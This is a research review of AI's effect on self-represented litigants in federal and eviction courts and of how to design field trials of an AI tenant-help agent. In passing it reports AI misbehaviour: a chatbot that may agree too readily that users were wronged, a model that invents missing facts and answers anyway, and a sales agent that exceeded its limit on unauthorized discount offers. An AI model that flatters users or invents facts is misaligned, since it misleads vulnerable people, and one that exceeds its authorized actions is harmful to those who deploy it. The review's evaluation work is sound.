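In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Plaintiffs account for nearly all the growth. About 19,700 plaintiffs a year sued without a lawyer between 2015 and 2022, compared with 39,167 in 2025.

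In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) counted only self-represented plaintiffs, in about 2.8 million cases. Their share rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to an average of 16.94% over the nearly three years afterward, and had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

The growth is largest in cases where plaintiffs have to write their own account of what happened. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% in 2010–2022 to 38% in 2025. The share fell in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings in California's small claims courts, which require only a one-page form, did not rise. One would expect this pattern if AI had made drafting easier.

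Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share then rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and too few by self-represented people, so 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI.

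### How AI-flagged complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, and scored each on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was and how many words typical of AI writing it contained. A few complaints from before ChatGPT scored above the cutoff for signs of AI drafting. After subtracting that baseline, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of later complaints not written on a standard court form show such signs.

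| Complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, not on a court form | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

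The last three rows cover only cases that had ended. The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse in court. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may be better at producing legal language than at stating the specific facts federal judges require. It may also lead people to file weaker cases, especially if a chatbot agrees too readily that they have been wronged. The win rates are almost useless for comparison, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and plaintiffs won about three of them.

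Shah and Levy compared outcomes before and after ChatGPT in all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, whether or not anyone had used AI. Dismissals by judges rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Shah and Levy see little change in these figures. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the fall in losses and the rise in settlements deserve more attention. But a dismissal is usually bad for the plaintiff too, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%.

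Neither study measured whether complaints have become clearer, a question Shah and Levy leave to future work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, mentions reports from some judges that AI has improved the organization of self-represented people's filings but not their arguments. These reports would fit Cohen-Sasson's results, but they are only impressions.

### Why the records don't isolate AI's effect

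Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no natural control group. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive for this reason. Georgetown Law points to other possible causes, including rising household debt and a retreat from federal enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, which may have left more people to sue on their own.

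Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, come closest to separating AI from these causes. They use prisoners, who have much less access to chatbots, as a comparison group. In 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose 6.6 percentage points more than among prisoners between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. This comparison rules out causes that affect both groups equally, such as a change in how a court counts cases, but not household debt or weaker consumer protection, which mainly affect people outside prison. About 90% of prisoners' cases already involved someone without a lawyer, so their share also had little room to rise. Still, the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints make it very likely that AI contributed to the increase.

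It is much harder to learn from these records whether AI helped the people who used it. Selection effects, which made earlier studies of lawyers misleading, are a problem here too. Some new plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer and may be worse off without one. Others would never have sued, so even a small settlement could leave them better off. The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs belong to the second group, but the records don't identify them. The success rate could therefore fall even if many of the people who filed benefited.

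Detection errors add to the uncertainty. Georgetown Law notes that AI detectors can wrongly flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased text. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare in this setting but doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses. Errors matter more for Cohen-Sasson's comparison of results. The flagged group includes some people who wrote every word themselves, and the other group includes people who used AI for research or light editing. If such errors are random, they make the two groups look more alike than they are.

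Unfinished cases could have the opposite effect and create a difference where none exists. AI flags became more common over time, so flagged cases are newer on average, and the new cases that have already ended are mostly the quick ones. Suppose that half of all complaints end in an early dismissal within six months, with or without AI, and the rest take 18 months to end some other way. A researcher looks at complaints filed one year ago and two years ago:

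| Per 100 complaints | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filed two years ago (all ended) | 40 | 60 |
| Filed one year ago (half ended) | 60 | 40 |
| Ended so far | 70 | 80 |
| Dismissed so far | 50 | 50 |
| Dismissals as a share of ended cases | 71% | 63% |

The flagged complaints appear to do about 9 points worse, although AI made no difference. Cohen-Sasson reports an actual gap in dismissals of 7.5 points and acknowledges that unfinished cases could affect it. Shah and Levy avoid the problem by using the same 180-day window for every case, but their results don't cover slower cases, which may be the stronger ones.

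### The load on courts

The records are better evidence about the courts' workload, because measuring it doesn't require knowing who used AI. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items on a case's official list, such as motions, responses and orders. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, so the number of cases per court must have grown by a factor of about:

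2.58 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.87

Most of the extra activity therefore comes from additional cases. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, possibly because lawyers use AI too.

Courts were still finishing about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic, but this meant finishing roughly twice as many, more than 4,000 a quarter compared with about 2,000 before ChatGPT. They may not be able to keep up that pace, since only Congress can add federal judgeships. The number of docket entries is only a rough measure of workload, because an entry can take a judge a minute or a week to deal with.

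Georgetown Law objects to calling these cases a burden, saying this blames people for using the only help they can afford. The larger number of cases has also produced more settlements, with those reached within 180 days rising from about 390 per quarter to more than 900. Shah and Levy don't report what the settlements were worth, but a court that counted only its own workload would miss this possible benefit.

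### Legal benchmarks assume a lawyer

AI models do well on many tests of legal reasoning, even though AI-flagged complaints have had weak results. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such tests measure only part of a lawyer's job. In a typical benchmark question, someone with legal training has already selected the relevant facts, put them in a sensible order and made the legal issue clear. The benchmarks also assume that a qualified person will check the answer.

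Lou and Shin cite research showing that people without lawyers often bury important facts in a long story or leave them out. A tenant facing eviction might write three paragraphs about a rude landlord and never mention the date on the notice. A lawyer would ask for the date, but a model may fill one in and answer anyway. The tenant would also have trouble noticing the mistake, especially if the answer confirmed what they already believed. Lou and Shin therefore treat benchmark scores as an upper limit on how well a model will serve people without lawyers. They also warn that the gap between scores and real performance could widen if developers improve models' reasoning but not their handling of missing facts.

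They illustrated their argument with a small experiment that added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. The models were well behind the best available in 2026, and the typing errors affected every fourth word, which is more than most people make. The experiment also left all the facts in place, so it didn't test the more serious problem of missing facts. The argument is more convincing than the experiment, and it matches the GDPval finding that GPT-5 did worse with less context.

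Williams describes a model rule that New York judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI in a filing, including people without lawyers, to understand the tool's limits and make sure that none of the cited cases are invented. Judges can penalize those who break the rule. Williams found no research on whether self-represented people can assess the quality of AI legal writing.

### The eviction notice trial in Los Angeles

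No completed randomized trial of AI legal help appears to have measured what happened in people's cases. One of the closest studies gave AI tools to legal aid workers and randomly selected some of them for extra training and support. Of the workers with extra support, 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62% of those with ordinary access, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*. Both groups had the tools, so the comparison tests the extra support, and the figures are workers' opinions rather than clients' results.

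A program in Los Angeles may begin to fill the gap. Since 2024, Stanford's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab have worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country. In 2023, more than half of tenants in the county's eviction cases did not file an answer, the formal response to a landlord's lawsuit. About a third of cases ended in a default judgment, in which the landlord wins because the tenant didn't respond. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* reports that nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants.

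The program's first trial tests a new version of the notice that the court sends to every tenant a landlord sues. The new notice uses plainer language and can include links to the case documents and to an online tool for completing an answer. Some tenants also get text message reminders. None of this is AI advice, but it addresses a problem that would also limit an AI adviser, because tenants who ignore the court's notice are unlikely to ask for help with an answer.

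The trial's registration is Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*. Caspi also co-led the Memphis trial. The plan covers 20,000 cases, with notices going out between April and September 2026 and the study ending in December 2027. The last digit of the case number determines which of ten combinations of notice and reminders a tenant gets. The clerk gives out numbers in the order cases arrive, so the digit should be unrelated to the strength of a case. Bernal and Caspi registered five main outcomes:

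| Outcome | What the court's records must show |
|---|---|
| Answer filed | A tenant filed a formal response |
| Default judgment | The court ruled for the landlord by default |
| Dismissal | The case ended in a dismissal |
| Representation | A tenant had a lawyer at some point |
| Eviction order | The court issued a writ of possession, which allows the sheriff to remove the tenant |

The notice could improve some of these without improving others. A tenant who files an answer avoids an immediate default but may still lose. The trial is also much more likely to detect a change in answers than the resulting change in evictions. With about 4,000 cases in each group compared, it can reliably detect a rise in answers of 3.1 percentage points, from about 40%. The smallest detectable change in eviction orders would be similar if those orders are about as common. A 3.1-point rise in answers would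 therefore produce a detectable fall in evictions only if nearly every additional answer prevented an eviction.

The researchers also hope to track tenants' credit scores and settlement terms, and to use phone location data to see whether the tenants move. Those results would be valuable because a tenant can avoid an eviction order by agreeing to leave, as some did in Memphis.

### The AI tools to be tested next

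Stanford University says the team will also pilot and evaluate three AI tools. The most developed is the Default Assistant, which helps court staff check whether a company suing over a debt has met the legal requirements for a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, and court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, for example because the company suing had waited too long. In 10%, the company had asked for too much. The researchers then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant that quotes the passages behind each recommendation. Students with the assistant judged 5.3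 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and worked about 26% faster.

The gain was less certain for the most serious defects, those that should have led the court to reject a case outright. The test included only 11 reviews of such cases, and students caught 8 without the assistant and 9 with it. The gain was much larger for excessive claims, where students caught 11 of 18 without the assistant and 17 of 18 with it. These are all process measures, because no real judgment depended on the students' answers.

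Unlike a chatbot for defendants, the Default Assistant could help people who never open their mail. But it would help only if staff acted on its warnings and judges refused or reduced more judgments. Even then, the company suing might correct its papers and win. A field trial would therefore need to follow cases long enough to see whether people ended up owing less or kept more of their wages.

The second tool will use people's answers about their situation to refer them to suitable legal help. It can raise the share of tenants with lawyers only if tenants follow the referral and the organization has room for them. If legal aid offices are already full, a better referral system might change which tenants get lawyers without increasing how many do. That could still be useful if the lawyers went to the tenants they could help most.

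The third is an online system for settling disputes, built with the American Arbitration Association and ODR.com. The Rhode Center acknowledges that many earlier systems failed to engage users or simply moved the court's obstacles online. The new one would help tenants only if both sides used it and tenants got better outcomes than they would have in court, so a high settlement rate alone would not show that it helps them.

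## Designing a field trial of an AI agent

Suppose a court wants to know whether an AI agent helps tenants respond to eviction suits. The agent asks about the rent, the landlord's notice and the condition of the home, looks for legal defenses, fills in the tenant's answer and sends reminders about the hearing. The Stanford Legal Design Lab has already explored whether AI could help a volunteer question a tenant, find possible defenses and produce California's answer form.

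An earlier trial in Arizona is a good reason to test such an agent before promoting it. *Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) describes a randomized study that gave tenants self-help information. The study found no evidence that the information improved court attendance or case results, and tenants who received it were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) summarizes what appears to be a later version of the same study, in which the help included a website that could fill in answers and counterclaims automatically. The researchers suspected that some tenants did enough to provoke their landlords but not enough to win. An agent could likewise lead tenants to file more answers and leave them worse off.

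### Whom to randomize, and when

The court can run the lottery at several points in a case, and each one answers a different question.

| When the lottery takes place | Who is in the trial | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord files the suit | Every tenant sued | What happens if the court offers the agent to everyone? |
| The tenant asks for help | Tenants who look for help | What does the agent add for people who come to a legal aid office? |
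| The tenant starts the answer form | Tenants who are already responding | Does the agent improve answers that tenants would probably have filed anyway? |

The last option would miss much of the possible benefit in Los Angeles, where more than half of tenants never file an answer. The second has the same weakness as the Harvard trial, because people who ask for help may be the ones who need it least. To address this in legal aid trials, Greiner and Pattanayak suggest randomly choosing people from the court's list of new cases and having the provider contact them instead of waiting for them to call.

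Randomizing early makes the agent's effect harder to detect, because many tenants will ignore the offer. If the agent raises the chance of a good result by 10 percentage points among users and half the tenants offered it use it, the average gain across everyone offered it is 5 points. If only a quarter use it, the average gain is 2.5 points, and the trial needs about four times as many tenants to detect it as it would to detect a 5-point gain.

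The lottery should assign whole cases, since two tenants on the same lease share one result. The court can exclude some cases, such as those in languages the agent handles badly, but it should do so before the lottery. If staff dropped unsuitable cases afterward, they might drop different kinds of cases from the two groups.

### What the control group gets

If the control group gets only the court's usual notice, the trial measures the agent's total benefit over current practice. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, a registered trial in Philadelphia, includes a group that receives no information. The trial is designed to distinguish tenants who don't know about their court date from those who know but don't think going to court will help. An agent would need different features to help each kind of tenant.

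Comparing the agent with a leaflet is a harder test, and it shows whether the court needs an agent at all. But the Arizona result shows that a leaflet may be harmful. If it led tenants to fight cases they couldn't win, an agent that did nothing useful could still have better results. A third group that received only the usual notice would reveal this.

Many tenants already have a general-purpose chatbot, so the court may want to know whether its own agent is better. It could send the control group a link to a chatbot and a short guide to using it. This trial would measure the value of the agent's specialized features, such as access to case records, but not the value of AI help as a whole. The trial could show no difference between the groups even if both did much better than tenants without AI.

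A court might accept a slightly worse result from an agent that is much cheaper than a lawyer, so a trial comparing the two can be designed as a non-inferiority trial. The team decides in advance how much worse the agent may be, then checks whether the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger shortfall. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the true rate of avoiding an eviction order is 77% in both groups, the trial needs about 1,110 tenants per group for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

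The margin needs a justification. In Memphis, offering tenants a lawyer lowered the rate of eviction judgments by 13.9 percentage points compared with emailing them about their rights. If lawyers were equally effective in this trial, a 5-point margin would let the agent pass even if its benefit were more than a third smaller than theirs.

### One main outcome

Whether the court issues an eviction order within 180 days of the suit is a better main outcome than whether the tenant files an answer. An agent that drafts answers will probably increase the number filed, but the tenant wants to keep the home or leave on better terms. The court already records whether it issued an order in each case, and a fixed period gives both groups the same time for their cases to finish.

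The team should register its main outcome before seeing any results. Bernal and Caspi registered five main outcomes for the Los Angeles notice trial. If a treatment had no effect on five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Los Angeles outcomes are related, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5% unless the researchers adjust for testing several outcomes.

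Greiner and Pattanayak learned from housing lawyers that tenants often have two measurable goals, avoiding eviction and paying the landlord less, and may trade one for the other. The team should therefore register the amount owed as a secondary outcome, especially after the Arizona result. It also needs to find out where tenants are living, because some avoid an eviction order by agreeing to leave.

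*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a standard form for reporting results. A team can also use the form to plan the trial, and if colleagues can't agree on how to fill it in, the design isn't finished. For example, they could write, "Among tenants sued in this county, offering version 3 of the agent changed the share with an eviction order within 180 days by X percentage points, compared with the court's usual notice."

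### How many tenants

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a true effect of a given size. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the agent and p₂ is the rate with the offer. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary.

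Suppose 72% of tenants avoid an eviction order without the agent, and the court wants to detect a rise to 77%:

n = 7.84 × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,190

The difference is squared, so small effects quickly become expensive to detect:

| Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 72% to 77% | 1,190 |
| 72% to 74.5% | 4,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 77% to 78% | 27,000 |

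The third row is similar to the situation in the Kenyan clinics, where treatment failed for 2.0% of the control group. Preventing a quarter of those failures would be a real achievement, but it would change the outcome for only 5 patients in every 1,000. The last row could represent two versions of the same agent, one slightly better than the other.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because false findings could mislead a young field. This would raise the sample size in the first row from 1,190 to about 2,020. The stricter level is reasonable for a published claim that AI prevents evictions, but a court choosing between two cheap services might put more weight on the risk of missing a real benefit.

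### When staff use the agent

These numbers hold only if each tenant's result is independent of the others. In some courthouses, volunteers would operate the agent with the tenant sitting beside them. A volunteer who learned questions from the agent on Monday could then ask a control tenant the same questions on Tuesday. One remedy is to randomly assign each volunteer to work always with the agent or always without it.

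But tenants who see the same volunteer tend to have more similar results, so each additional tenant adds less information. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the multiplier that corrects for this:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tenants per volunteer, and ρ is the within-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between volunteers. The formula assumes that each volunteer sees the same number of tenants, and unequal numbers usually increase the required sample size. With 91 tenants per volunteer and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial then needs about 2,260 tenants per group instead of 1,190, which means 25 volunteers per group.

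Even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the required size of the trial. It also means that with only ten volunteers per group, the trial can never provide more information than 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 independent tenants per group would, however long it runs and however many tenants each volunteer sees. Getting more information than that would require more volunteers.

The Kenyan trial averaged about 91 patients per clinical officer, although Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a multiplier of 1.5. Randomizing officers didn't fully separate the groups, since colleagues at the same clinic could talk about cases. A software error also briefly gave some control officers access to the AI, which affected 45 visits. The researchers point out that any such mixing would make the tool look less effective than it was.

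Randomizing whole clinics would have prevented most of this mixing between officers, but it would have raised the multiplier to about 6.8, given the same correlation of 0.01 and an average of 584 patients per clinic in the main analysis. With only eight of the 16 clinics in each group, chance could also easily have put the clinics with the sickest patients in one group. Accepting some mixing may be better, provided the team records how much takes place.

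### Control tenants who find AI elsewhere

A court can't stop tenants in the control group from using a chatbot. Some free tools specialize in tenant law. Oregon Law Help's *Tenant First Aid* describes one that volunteers built on an OpenAI model to answer Oregon renters' questions using the state's laws.

In the earlier example, the agent adds 10 points for the half of tenants who use it, raising the overall rate from 72% to 77%. If 20% of the control group find an equally good tool, and use in the offered group stays the same, the control group's rate rises to 74%. The difference shrinks to 3 points, and the trial needs about 3,200 tenants per group instead of 1,190.

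The smaller figure correctly estimates what the court's agent adds when tenants already have chatbots, but it would be misleading as an estimate of the effect of AI help compared with none. The team should therefore ask a random sample from both groups which tools they used, with the same wording and timing, because the agent's own logs don't show what the control group did.

Excluding control tenants who used a chatbot from the analysis would bring back the selection effects that the lottery prevents.

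### People who disappear from the data

Results can also go missing for some participants. This does little harm if few are missing and the reasons are unrelated to the treatment, but an agent could affect who stays in touch. For example, tenants who liked the agent might be more likely to answer the survey than those who lost their homes after using it.

The Kenyan trial had excellent follow-up, yet it shows how sensitive a rare outcome can be. Agweyu and colleagues lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. A simple check is to recalculate the results under the most extreme assumptions:

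| Assumption about lost patients | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as in the main analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Treatment failed for all those in the AI group and none in the control group | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Treatment failed for all those in the control group and none in the AI group | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Neither extreme is likely, and these raw rates don't include the trial's adjustment for clinics. But the outcomes of fewer than 1% of the patients could have reversed the raw comparison. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix this, because a larger trial with the same pattern of losses would have the same bias.

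One advantage of an eviction trial is that court records cover even tenants who never answer the phone. For information that only a survey can provide, the team could try hard to reach a small random sample of tenants, which is usually more informative than making a weak attempt to reach everyone.

### Other tenants in the queue

A lottery gives a fair comparison between two groups, but the treatment may affect the control group too. Suppose each group has 1,000 tenants, a legal aid office can take 200 tenants in total, and the agent is very good at getting its users to apply early. Without the agent, 100 tenants from each group would have found a lawyer. With it, the office takes 150 from the group offered the agent and 50 from the control group.

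If lawyers prevent an eviction order for 20 of every 100 clients, they prevent 30 orders in the offered group and 10 in the control group. The agent prevents no evictions, because lawyers would prevent 40 in total with or without it. But comparing the groups suggests that the agent prevented 20 evictions per 1,000 tenants, or 2 percentage points. Researchers call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's result.

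Tannenbaum faced a similar problem on hotel websites, where a room booked through one sales agent was no longer available to visitors in the other groups. The plan was to record sold-out dates and repeat the analysis without them. An eviction trial could record the weeks when legal aid offices were full and check whether the agent's advantage appeared only in those weeks.

A more thorough remedy uses two lotteries. The first assigns some courthouses to offer the agent to 20% of tenants and others to 80%. The second picks which tenants at each courthouse receive the offer. If control tenants do worse at the 80% courthouses, the agent's users are probably gaining at their expense. If control tenants do better there, perhaps neighbors are sharing advice or landlords have become more careful with everyone. This design needs many courthouses, so a single court would have to join with others.

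### Which version is on trial?

An AI agent may change during a trial, unlike a drug, whose ingredients stay the same. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which is about AI that analyzes research data, strictly defines a version as one fixed combination of the model, its settings, its instructions and its tools. This definition also suits a legal agent. The agent becomes a new version if the provider updates the model without changing its name, or if the agent carries lessons from earlier cases into the next one.

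For the eviction agent, the team should also specify how people will supervise it. An agent whose drafts go straight to tenants provides a different service from one whose drafts a lawyer corrects first, even with the same software. Prompts matter too, particularly when the trial compares two models. Tannenbaum reports that an experienced sales trainer spent 14 hours writing extra instructions for the rival model, as long as the company had spent tuning its own agent's prompt. Without that matching effort, the trial might mostly have compared how much work went into the prompts.

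The simplest approach is to freeze the agent during the trial. The Kenyan trial used one release of GPT-4o with fixed settings and a version-controlled prompt, so it is clear what the researchers tested. But by the time anyone reads the result, it describes an old product, which is why Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark".

How much that matters depends on the finding. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that models and screens change quickly, while a tool's functions, such as giving feedback on mistakes, may be more stable, and its teaching aims even more so. For tenants, a finding that reminders get more people to hearings would probably still hold with a new model, but a measured rate of invented legal defenses would not.

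A trial can also let the agent change under rules written in advance. The court might allow an update each quarter if the new version passes the same tests as the old one. The trial then measures the effect of a service updated under those rules, which may be closer to what the court would run in practice. But if the effect changes during the trial, you can't tell from the overall average which update was responsible.

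### Randomizing between versions

To measure the effect of an update, the team can keep the control group and randomly assign new tenants in the offered group to the old or new version. The comparison has to use tenants from the same months. In Memphis, the effect of lawyers fell sharply after rental assistance ended. If a court introduced a new model then and compared results before and after, it would blame the model for the effect of losing that assistance.

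Most courts have too few cases to detect a one-point difference between versions. They could still use the lottery to compare more sensitive measures, such as how many tenants finish the form, and to check that an update hasn't made evictions much more common.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reducing the cost of a trial by reusing data from trials of earlier versions of the model. It cites work showing that if a new model's predictions are similar to the old one's, the old trial's results can be used to bound how much the two models' effects differ. This method suits a model that predicts whether a patient is at high risk. It would be harder to apply to an agent that writes a different statement each time, unless the team compared simpler decisions, such as which defense to raise.

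A trial can randomize supervision separately from the agent's version. Among tenants who get the agent, one coin toss could choose the version and another could decide whether a lawyer reviews the draft, so every tenant counts in both comparisons. The Los Angeles trial uses this approach, called a factorial design. It combines five notice conditions with the presence or absence of text reminders, so Bernal and Caspi can compare about 10,000 cases with reminders to 10,000 without them. They can detect a 1.9-point change in answers this way, but only a 4.3-point change between any two of the ten combinations. The design is less helpful for learning whether review matters more for one version than the other, because detecting such a difference takes about four times as many tenants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

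### Starting small

Before any lottery, the agent can work in the background on real cases without anyone acting on its drafts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this shadow deployment for high-risk uses, followed by limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. In shadow mode, lawyers could compare the agent's drafts with the answers that legal aid staff filed. They would learn whether the agent misread the notice, but not whether a frightened tenant would have understood its questions.

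The next stage might cover 200 tenants, with a lawyer checking every draft before it goes out. The court could then add one courthouse at a time. If it chooses the order at random, the rollout is also a trial, with the courthouses still waiting as the control group. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, since most of the data with the agent will come from later months. With only a handful of courthouses, the result will also be imprecise.

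### Watching for rare harms

A trial large enough to study evictions can still miss rare harms. If none of 1,190 users gets a wrong filing deadline, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,190, or 0.25%. Some harms are also hard to attribute because tenants miss deadlines for reasons unrelated to the AI, so someone has to read individual cases to work out what happened.

In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Researchers had to report each death or hospital admission to the board within 48 hours of learning about it. Tannenbaum describes weekly checks for harm on each website. The agent exceeded the limit on unauthorized discount offers on two sites, which were paused for five site-days in total. Keeping both sites in the main analysis was right because removing them would have hidden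 the harm from an unsafe agent.

A field trial in eviction cases could use similar rules. The court would pause the agent after any confirmed instance of it giving a wrong deadline, and lawyers would review every case in which someone using the agent lost by default. The team should not check the main outcome every week and stop as soon as the agent looks successful, because each extra check makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checks, but the team has to choose them in advance.

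### Ratings before and during the trial

Expert ratings are most useful before release, when they can stop a bad version from reaching anyone. Housing lawyers could rate answers by the agent and by legal aid staff to the same cases, without knowing who wrote each answer. These should include past cases and cases designed to provoke dangerous mistakes. Simulated tenants can test whether the agent asks good questions, but one simulator isn't enough. Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark on which models' scores with two simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24.

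During the trial, lawyers can rate a random sample of cases from both groups, as physicians did in Kenya. This would help explain a disappointing result. If neither the ratings nor evictions improved, the agent probably needs work. If the ratings rose but evictions stayed the same, the team should look at how tenants used the answers and how judges and landlords responded.

However, the lawyers can rate only the answers that tenants file, and the agent may change who files. If it persuades many tenants with weak cases to respond, the average rating of filed answers could fall even though nobody's answer got worse. To keep the comparison fair, the lawyers should sample from all cases and give the lowest score to those where the tenant filed nothing.

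### Why a good predictor can be a bad substitute

Even if highly rated answers usually win, using ratings in place of a long trial can mislead. Medical researchers call such a substitute measure a surrogate endpoint. For example, heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose heartbeats had responded well to treatment. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

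The irregular beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. In a 1996 review of surrogate endpoints, Fleming and DeMets explained several ways this can happen. The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome, or the treatment may also act through another path that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

Ratings of tenants' answers to eviction suits could fail for both reasons. Suppose half of 2,000 tenants have good evidence, such as rent receipts and photographs. Sixty percent of the tenants with good evidence keep their homes, compared with 20% of the others, and the wording of the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Good evidence also makes it easier to write an answer that lawyers rate highly.

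| Per 1,000 tenants | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated good: strong evidence | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Answers rated good: weak evidence | 100 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| All answers rated good | 50% | 80% |
| Kept their home, if rated good | 52% | 42.5% |
| Kept their home, if not rated good | 28% | 30% |
| All tenants who kept their home | 40% | 40% |

Tenants with good answers do better in both groups, so the ratings predict results. From the figures without the agent, we would expect an increase in good answers from 50% to 80% to raise the share of homes kept from 40% to about 47%. The share stays at 40% because the agent improved the writing but didn't change the evidence.

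The Arizona study suggests how a higher-rated document could lead to a worse result. An answer might provoke the landlord into seeking a quick eviction, and a lawyer rating the document wouldn't see that effect.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding test for surrogates. Once we know the surrogate's value for a person, also knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the outcome. The surrogate in the table fails this test, because among tenants with good answers, 52% keep their homes without the agent and 42.5% keep them with it. It is hard to show in one trial that a surrogate passes, because a small sample can easily miss a remaining difference.

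Later researchers, including Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues in 2000, compared results across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. For the eviction agent, each version at each group of courthouses could supply one point on a graph of effect on ratings against effect on evictions. The team would need a control group in every place, and it would need more points than three versions in one county could supply to see a pattern.

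A relationship built this way might still not hold for a new kind of agent. If every version so far has improved the legal arguments, the graph is little help in predicting outcomes for one that gets higher ratings through better formatting. Ratings can help the team choose which version to test, and the trial can measure whether tenants benefit.

### What happens when everyone has the agent

A lottery among individual tenants measures the agent's effect under the court's current rules and workload, but not any changes the agent causes in them. In the Harvard students' trial, the case that changed the state's benefit rules counted as just one case. If an agent helped uncover an unlawful practice by a large landlord, that would also count as just one case.

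If every tenant used the agent, the court's workload could change first. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* (Greiner and Griffin, 2026) reports that in Albuquerque, three judges each hear 20 eviction cases in about two hours on a weekday morning, an average of six minutes per case. Tenants rarely contest these cases. A judge could give extra time to one tenant who arrives with a detailed answer, but not to all 20, so the benefit might be smaller for everyone than it was for the few people in a trial. It could also be larger if many good answers forced the court to hire more judges or forced landlords to drop weak cases.

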